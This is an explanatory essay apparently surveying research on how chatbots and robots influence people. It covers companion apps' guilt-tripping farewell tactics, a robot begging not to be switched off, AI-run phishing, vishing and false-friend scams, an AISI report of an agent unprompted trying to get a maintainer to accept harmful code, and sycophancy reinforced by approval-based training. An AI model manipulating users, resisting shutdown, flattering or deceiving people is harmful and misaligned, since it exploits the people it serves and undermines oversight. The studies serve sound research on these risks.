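Researchers have tested these pairings very unevenly. They have tested the helpless chatbot's plea directly in conversation. A large trial covered friendship, but it included no requests for favours from the friendly model. In the experiment on cutting a single parent's pay, people followed an AI manager somewhat less closely than a human one. The idea that a chatbot can exploit a patient's duties is mostly inferred from how people treat human experts.

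### "Be a voter"

Altercasting can be as slight as using a noun instead of a verb. In 2011, Bryan, Walton and colleagues reported that turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who had answered survey questions about being a voter than among people who had answered questions about voting. The survey had only ten items, and people completed it online on the day before an election or on election day. If such a small change in wording raised turnout that much, a chatbot might get people to do things just by telling them who they are.

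The result has not held up. *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior* describes a large field experiment that repeated and extended the design and found that the noun did no better than the verb. FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two further attempts as failures. In one, Gerber, Huber and Fang tried to match the psychological conditions of the original more closely. They tested the wording in a prominent election and found no evidence that the noun raised turnout, even in competitive states.

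This casts some doubt on the effect of the identity labels in the petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Every other approach also raised signing, so the label may have added nothing to the effect of a friendly conversation about the petition. But a chatbot, unlike a survey, can repeat the label and quote the user's own words in support of it. To find out whether that helps, researchers would need to compare conversations that differ only in the label.

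### Should a chatbot sound like an authority or a peer?

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied how a chatbot talked while keeping its role the same. They had 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of "Alex", a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The researchers instructed the authoritative versions to make statements and say "we", and the submissive versions to apologise, ask questions and say "I". Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

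Neither authority nor the style of reasoning made a detectable difference to donations. Pessimistic versions raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The pessimistic Alex also left people in a worse mood, and they found it less trustworthy and less competent. If the extra giving is real, greater confidence in the chatbot can't explain it, and people may have given partly because they felt bad.

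The result for authority is weak evidence. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59 per cent correctly identified whether Alex was authoritative or submissive, and fewer than one in four recognised the optimistic, submissive versions as submissive, so many people in the main experiment probably didn't notice the difference. Alex was also a fundraiser with no power over anyone in every version, so the experiment tested an authoritative tone rather than a position of authority.

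People who felt closer to Alex, the fundraiser, donated more, by about €1 for each point on a seven-point scale. However, Genç and colleagues measured closeness after people had chosen their donation, so giving more may have made them feel closer.

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) varied the persuader's role, though with a humanoid robot, Pepper. Pepper took 32 volunteers through difficult memory and attention tasks. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, participants gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could see how far each person moved. Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. It was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it took money away for wrong ones.

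Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by one. Men seemed particularly averse to the authoritative robot. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports that Pepper played the researcher for one group and was the only "person" they dealt with. For the other group, Saunderson was the researcher and Pepper helped. Another possible explanation is that people trusted the peer robot's suggestions more because the human scientist beside it seemed to vouch for it. Participants were also trying to remember things correctly, so taking the robot's suggestion didn't go against any view about what they ought to do.

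An AI can also act as the user's fellow listener. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports an experiment in which one chatbot argued for healthier eating to 480 people in Japan. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, listened alongside the participant. Yuu was sceptical at first. In two of those groups it agreed with the first chatbot in the third of five turns, and in the other it remained sceptical throughout. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

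People who had chatted with Yuu, an AI companion, and then saw it become persuaded changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it stay sceptical. A sceptical Yuu led to significantly less change than no Yuu, while a persuaded Yuu did not lead to significantly more. The clearest effect was therefore that a sceptical companion helped people resist persuasion, rather than that people followed the AI, as the paper's title suggests. Two defiant "teachers" had a similar effect in one version of Milgram's experiment.

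Among people who saw Yuu change its mind, those who had first had a friendly chat with it changed by 0.43 points more than those who had not. This is one of the few direct signs that a little companionship makes an AI's example more influential. However, Sasaki and Inaba measured only what people said they would like to eat, and few people have a considered judgement against regular meals.

### When the user says goodbye

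Companion apps mostly earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to keep users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what the apps' chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether users say goodbye to a chatbot rather than just closing the window. In three collections, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations the share was over half.

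The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. No human users took part. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- *Premature exit* suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- *Fear of missing out* hints at something worth staying for.
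- *Emotional neglect* implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- *Emotional pressure to respond* puts questions to the user that seem to demand an answer.
- *Ignoring the user's intent* carries on as though there had been no goodbye.
- *Physical or coercive restraint* describes the chatbot holding the user back, or implies that they need its permission to go.

Replies were manipulative 59 per cent of the time on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4 per cent, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31.2 per cent.

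Every conversation was new and short, so these tactics weren't a response to a long relationship. It is less clear whether the companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might object to a goodbye whatever the company wanted.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie. A pop-up then told them to send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or a message using one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

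| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Premature exit | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
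| Ignoring the user's intent | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five messages kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, fits the number of messages people sent. The time they stayed rose about sixfold at most, so even the most effective message kept the average person for little more than a minute and a half.

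Premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common tactics in the apps but the least effective in the experiment. If companies had tuned their chatbots to keep users as long as possible, we would expect the apps to hint more often at something worth staying for. However, regular users may respond differently from the experiment's participants, who had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier.

### Curiosity, anger, guilt and good manners

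Participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt after Jessie's reply, and whether they had thought they would enjoy continuing. The researchers then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another happens through a third, such as a feeling. Because they didn't assign the feelings at random, this analysis gives weaker evidence than the comparison of the messages.

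Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because an angry person may send a rebuke and then leave. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects.

The result for guilt fits poorly with the theory that a helpless chatbot turns its user into a rescuer, since someone who walks away from a rescue should feel guilty. The emotional neglect message, in which Jessie pleads "I exist solely for you, remember?", also had the weakest effect of the five. But a single short conversation gives a user little time to become a rescuer, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected that it might not produce much guilt.

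Manners may have mattered more. The researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the person had sent at least one more message. The person replied politely in 42.8 per cent of them, was curious in 30.5 per cent and pushed back in 14.8 per cent. Politeness was most common after the premature exit and emotional neglect tactics, at about 55 per cent. One person reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Courtesy is also a duty that comes with the role of conversation partner, and people feel it towards strangers.

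In three-quarters of these conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving. This does not necessarily mean they stayed against their own decision, because the researchers had told everyone to say goodbye and then told them they could stay as long as they wanted. Many may have had no wish to leave. Others were already leaving, since typing "I really must go" is part of leaving politely. It is also reasonable to stay if there is something more to hear. Researchers could test this better by letting users set their own bedtime and counting how many were still typing after it.

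The fear-of-missing-out message is more like a cliffhanger than altercasting, and it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. After the longer chat, people who received it rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for people who received a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the neutral group did.

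The message that played on fear of missing out also made people least inclined to leave. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of Jessie's messages as part of an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average out of 100 was 74 for restraint, 70 for emotional neglect, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for fear of missing out, even though people rated the fear-of-missing-out message as more manipulative than the neutral one. A company that used fear of missing out would apparently keep people chatting without driving them away.

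### A plea not to be switched off

A machine can also plead not to be switched off. In the best-known experiment on this, which Aike Horstmann and colleagues published in 2018, 85 people did tasks with a small humanoid robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those 43 left it on. People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected than if it stayed silent.

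Horstmann and colleagues also varied whether the robot behaved socially or like a machine during the tasks. People hesitated longest when the machine-like robot objected. The researchers suggest that its emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of it. Surprise, rather than pity, may therefore explain some of the hesitation.

Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and they had no particular reason to think they should switch it off. Their choice shows that people will do a machine a small favour when it asks, but not whether they would do so against their own judgement, for example if the robot were keeping a patient awake. The robot was also in the room with them, whereas a companion chatbot has only text or a voice. Jessie's emotional neglect message is the closest equivalent in text, and it kept users about 26 seconds longer.

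### A month with a friendly model

People who use a companion app may talk to it every day for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that came closer to this pattern of use, by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

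The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that they added to its internal calculations. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They produced five versions by changing the amount, and randomly assigned each person to one of them. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations.

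At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues used to measure *separation distress*. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They also rose over the month for everyone, slightly faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less and less understood by the model. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

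Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap opening between liking something and wanting it, a pattern that also occurs, much more severely, in addiction. By their classification, 23 per cent of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

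After a month of conversations with the model, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. They had reported more separation distress than those who just left (66 points against 36). Some were probably only being polite, but politeness alone doesn't explain why the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the model once, a month earlier. However, people were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

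Moderately warm versions led to the most goodbyes, but the coldest versions also had raised rates, and overall the warm versions led to no more goodbyes than the cold ones. Saying goodbye to the coldest version left 15.8 per cent of people feeling worse, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the others. Perhaps those people had hoped for a kinder reply.

Moderate warmth also produced the strongest attachment in the ratings, while the warmest version put people off. Ordinary models are not far from that moderate level. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at 0.28 on their scale, where 0.5 produced the most attachment and 1 was the warmest version.

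Using the warm versions for a month had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. But on a scale from tool to friend, users of the warm versions placed the model 14 points closer to friend, although the average user still saw it as more of a tool. If feeling the duties of friendship depends on seeing someone as a friend, the warm versions moved people some way towards feeling those duties.

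*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists four signs of a relationship between a person and a robot: it lasts beyond the first few weeks of novelty, the person seeks contact voluntarily, they say the relationship matters to them, and they show distress at an actual rather than imagined separation. Four weeks is barely long enough for the first sign, and the study required participants to talk to the model every weekday, so those conversations aren't evidence of the second. The sadness in the last week and the voluntary goodbyes are therefore better evidence of attachment than the ratings from earlier weeks.

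Kirk and colleagues never had the model ask participants for anything, so we don't know what they would have done for it. They may have told it a lot, since they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and the warm versions raised this by another 2.5 points. To test whether friendship can override someone's judgement, researchers could ask people on the first day what they would never tell the model, then have the model ask for it on the last day.

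## How is conversational AI used to obtain secrets, money or access from people?

The friendly model in Kirk and colleagues' trial kept people company for a month and never asked them for anything, whereas con artists befriend people to ask for secrets, money or access. In experiments, language models have got personal details, clicks and made-up passwords out of many participants, sometimes doing as well as the humans they were compared with. Most of these participants probably acted on something false, like the Nadia who believed in the consent form, rather than overriding their own judgement.

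### Four steps and what they cost

A social engineering attempt usually has four parts. The attacker chooses a *pretext*, a false story about who he is and why he is getting in touch. He builds trust, which may take one sentence or several months. He makes his request and adds urgency, such as a deadline, so the target has less time to check the story.

A pretext is more convincing if it fits the target, and finding out what fits used to take time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that they took about 23 minutes to research each person manually and another 10 to write an email. Their AI tool did both for about four cents.

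In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text and, after weeks or months, steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had put to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. These staff worked by text and largely from scripts, so a language model could take over much of what they did.

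Models save gangs less work on the last two steps, setting a deadline and asking for money. A person can set a deadline with no extra effort. The gangs hand the victim to senior staff before asking for money, because a mistake at that point would waste weeks of work.

### A chatbot that asks personal questions

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to reveal personal details during an ordinary chat. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each pairing one of three freely available models with one of four sets of instructions. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and could talk about anything they liked.

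The *benign* chatbot had no instructions to collect anything. The *direct* one openly asked for personal details throughout the conversation. The *user-benefits* one addressed the person's question before asking for personal details. The *reciprocal* one did the same, but also expressed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots disclosed something, and more than 80 per cent responded to every personal question. People disclosed almost nothing to the benign chatbot. When a form asked for personal details before the chat, in return for a more personalised service, only 24 per cent of people gave any.

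The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most information, in similar amounts. The reciprocal chatbot collected less, though still far more than the benign one, and it drew the least suspicion of the three. People trusted it as much as they trusted the benign chatbot, and none reported feeling uncomfortable. With the direct chatbot, people showed discomfort in about a third of conversations, and one said it felt like an interrogation.

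Many people protected themselves by lying. The researchers compared some of the answers with the participants' records on the recruitment website and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbot and only 4 to the reciprocal one. Giving a false name lets someone withhold their real one without the awkwardness of refusing, and people probably find it easier to lie to a chatbot than to a person.

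Zhan and colleagues consider reciprocity clearly the most effective strategy, although it didn't draw the most answers. An attacker may well prefer fewer answers if they are true and come from someone who suspects nothing. The result also supports the idea that a chatbot can exploit the role of a friend, because people confide in a listener who seems to confide in them.

It is less clear that anyone acted against their judgement. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which few would call secrets, and less often their health conditions and income. The researchers didn't ask beforehand what each person wanted to keep private. Some people answered truthfully while objecting that the chatbot asked for too much information. They most resemble Nadia, who was worn down, but they may not have minded answering.

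### Emails written for one reader

*Phishing* means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving something away, and *spear phishing* tailors the message to its target. An email only starts a conversation, but researchers have compared AI with humans more often in phishing than in any other kind of social engineering.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), between 69 and 79 per cent of recipients clicked on phishing emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules, compared with 30 to 44 per cent for emails from a GPT model. A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people, mostly at universities, who had signed up to receive what they thought would be targeted marketing. The click rate was 54 per cent both for emails written by AI and for those written by human experts. It was 56 per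 cent when a person checked and corrected the AI's emails.

The tie is less impressive than it looks because the AI wrote a separate email for each recipient, while the experts wrote one for their whole group of about 25. The click rate for human-written emails had also fallen since the earlier experiment, which did as much to close the gap as the AI's improvement. The two experiments used different participants and emails, so the change over time is hard to interpret.

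*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run with about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A senior researcher wrote phishing emails to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The AI wrote its emails from the same kind of public information, and each cost about three cents.

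| Trial | Generic email | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

In the German trial, the human did more than twice as well as the AI, perhaps because this time the human also wrote to each person individually. The researchers deliberately used only models that an attacker could run on his own computers, so stronger models might narrow the gap. All click rates were low, probably because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

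Personalising emails seems to have raised the click rate by a factor of one and a half to two in a study by Czybik and colleagues. They report that it almost tripled the rate, but this probably overstates the effect, because they could personalise emails only for people with information about them online, and most people who received generic emails had none. The lower estimate comes from comparing personalised emails with generic ones sent to people who did have information online. Roughly 5 per cent of those people clicked when a human had written the generic email, and 7 per cent when an AI had.

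The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on a personalised email, at 6.3 per cent compared with more than 12 per cent for everyone else. They may be warier, or the model may have made more mistakes when it had more to summarise. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a survey in which people found the most personalised AI-written emails the most convincing, but grew suspicious when a detail was wrong, vague or inappropriate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal. Both studies asked for opinions about emails, and people may behave differently in their own inboxes.

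### A caller with a job title

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that holds telephone conversations using a language model and a synthetic voice. Unlike an email, it can answer the target's questions. They recruited 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up information about it, some of it confidential. Each secretary took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were innocent. In the third, the caller posed as someone with a reason to ask, such as a colleague from IT support, and tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

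Overall, 52 per cent of the secretaries gave the information away, but the rate depended on what the researchers had told them beforehand. Of the 60 told only to behave professionally, 46 (77 per cent) disclosed it. Another 60 were told that callers had tricked the company before and that protecting its information was their responsibility, and 20 of them (33 per cent) still disclosed it.

The role may explain part of the first figure. A secretary's job is to help callers, and people who had no other instructions seem to have put that duty first. Some of those who kept the secret stayed in the role by offering to pass the caller to a colleague or asking for the request by email. An IT department also has some authority over passwords, so obedience may have played a part.

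The researchers had just given the secretaries in the last group a clear boundary, but it protected an imaginary company, and nobody stood to lose anything if a secretary crossed it. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a practised fraudster. The AI was cheap, at between $0.50 and $1.16 for each successful call.

### A week with a false friend

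Gressel and colleagues tested the slower approach. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made small typing errors, delayed its replies, and had instructions to deny being an AI. Both followed a plan based on real scams, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

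The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A few suspected it at some point, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

This trial comes close to the missing experiment on whether friendship with a chatbot makes people do what it asks. However, the difference in installations was only about six people. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred the second app. The human partners were doing this as part of their normal jobs and lacked a professional scammer's experience. The trial shows that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and then get a small favour, but it is weak evidence that AI would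 be better at this than the people who run these scams.

In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every scam-gang insider said that workers used ChatGPT daily. The workers mostly used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies. No insider described a scam run entirely by AI, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

In all of these cases, people had decided to deceive somebody. *Incident Report* (August 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in which an AI agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and it can't yet say whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

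### Why a firm rule may not help

A shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a book a chatbot recommends knows that somebody wants to sell it, and she can discount the chatbot's praise. The target of a fraud also weighs reasons for acting, but in a situation that doesn't exist. A caller who poses as a colleague can bypass a secretary's judgement without overriding it, because she may give him a password while still believing that she should never give one to a stranger.

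This makes her different from Milgram's participants, many of whom were visibly torn about what they were doing. A deception can succeed without causing any conflict, so we can't predict much about who will be deceived from their distress or from how strongly they believe in the rule. Whether they check who is calling matters more.

Longer frauds can also involve pressure. In romance-baiting, the fake investment platform shows large profits, and early withdrawals often succeed. Later, the scammers invent fees that victims must pay to take their money out. A victim who pays because she thinks the fee will release her savings is acting on a false belief. But the scammers also press victims to invest more money quickly, before they miss their chance. If she had promised herself to stop at $5,000 but sends another $2,000 while thinking she shouldn't, she has been worn down as well as deceived.

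Most fraud victims would regret paying once they learned the truth, which is one sign that the influence went against their judgement. The experiments can't reproduce this because their participants had little to regret, having given away invented passwords or installed a harmless app.

### What the police can count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers online crime that Americans reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first edition to count AI-related cases separately. According to the news site PPC Land, 22,364 of just over a million complaints in 2025 mentioned AI (about 2 per cent), and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (about 4 per cent).

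The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubled people's losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI. According to the FBI, investment scams of all kinds cost victims $8.6 billion, and romance scams cost them $929 million.

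These are reported losses, and not all of the AI-related ones involve a conversation with a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* mentions phishing emails and faked audio and video among the uses of AI. So the total can't show how much money people lost through conversations with chatbots.

Larger figures usually estimate something other than what criminals have gained by using AI. Gressel and colleagues, writing about romance-baiting, cite a figure of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts over four years. But romance-baiting gangs still depend on human workers, so the figure doesn't show how much AI added. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they base this on an economic model, not on criminals' financial records.

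The FBI thinks its figures on AI use in scams may be too low, iTnews reports. Victims can report AI use only if they know or suspect it, and most participants in Gressel and colleagues' trial did not suspect that AI was involved after a week of daily messages.

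## How often does this happen in ordinary use, and why?

A chatbot can mislead someone even when nobody has told it to. In a study of 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting what the user believed. For a heavily used chatbot, that could still mean tens of thousands of conversations a day. Users had usually asked for the confirmation or decision they got, and training models on users' approval makes such replies more likely.

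### What the researchers counted

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and two are affiliated with the University of Toronto. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she normally wouldn't, or write her a public comment that misstates her position.

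This covers more than acting against one's considered judgement. It would include the Nadia who believed in the consent form, but also someone who picked up a false belief and never acted on it.

Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, the doctor could mislead the patient, whether or not that happens.

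A small model first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". The potential for reality distortion was mild if the chatbot left a wrong statistic uncorrected, and severe if it confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. Action distortion was severe when a user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

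The table applies the rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it to 100 million conversations, the daily volume that Sharma and colleagues assume for a large chatbot.

| What the classifier flagged | Rate | In 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |
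| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had taken a distorted action | 0.018% | 18,000 |

These figures count conversations, not people. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who had one conversation a day would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one severe case of the first kind in a year, but the risk is uneven. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion (9.5 per cent in Anthropic's chart), compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. A few people who talk to Claude about their troubles every night may account for many of the 76,000. The calculation also assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which nobody has shown.

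### What a transcript leaves out

To check the classifier, one person graded 50 conversations on seven features each. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74 per cent of the time and came within one grade 96 per cent of the time. This is decent agreement, but it doesn't show how many of the rare severe cases are real. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, there would be about 50 false alarms in 100,000 conversations, and it flagged only 76 for severe reality distortion. The researchers couldn't detect an error rate that small by checking 50 conversations, which they had chosen to include plenty of severe ones.

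Other errors lower the estimate. The first filter threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have graded moderate or severe. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they missed anything that built up over weeks, and they couldn't follow users after a conversation ended. We also don't know what these users would have believed without Claude, since some already had their suspicions when they arrived.

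The signs of distorted action are the closest thing in ordinary use to evidence that people acted against their own judgement. In around 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many then regretted it. The summaries include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second suggests the person had a view and overrode it. But people also regret messages that get a cold reply, and they might have called the same words their own if the reply had been kind. There is no record of what these users thought before they asked for help.

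### Users who asked to be told

Some users treated Claude as an authority over them. They called it "Master", "Daddy" or "guru", asked permission for everyday decisions and said that it knew better than they did. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. This was the rarest of four factors that the researchers thought might make distortion more likely. The others were attachment, dependency and vulnerability (for example, after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis). Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations.

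The most common role users gave Claude was expert or mentor, which is often harmless. The classifier also flagged sexual role-play and even conversations in which users made Claude call *them* master, the reverse of the pattern it was meant to detect. Still, among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users deferred more to Claude. We can't tell from this whether deference leads people to act on bad advice or whether people already acting on it become more deferential.

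Users in these conversations asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and they rarely argued with the answer. In most of the experiments, by contrast, researchers gave a chatbot an aim and it tried to influence people who hadn't asked for its opinion. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and seldom by making things up. Anthropic concludes that users were giving up their judgement voluntarily. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the pattern fits it.

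Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on a script or moral verdict from Claude, but above average when the user had adopted a false belief. This makes sense, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and they rate the whole conversation rather than the reply that misled them.

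In the same ratings data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots on people's approval, which can reinforce misleading replies if people approve of them. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the reply less accurate or the advice worse.

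Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 per cent of its replies and corrects it in 80 per cent, and agreeing scores one point more. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 40 per cent. With β at 2, it rises to 65 per cent. A model that began by agreeing only 1 per cent of the time would still be under 3 per cent with β at 1, so the training does most damage where the model was already wavering.

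Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. Publicly available reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated more replies and kept only the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Whether training on approval produces flattery therefore depends on what the raters tended to reward.

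*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, along with other changes, and believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

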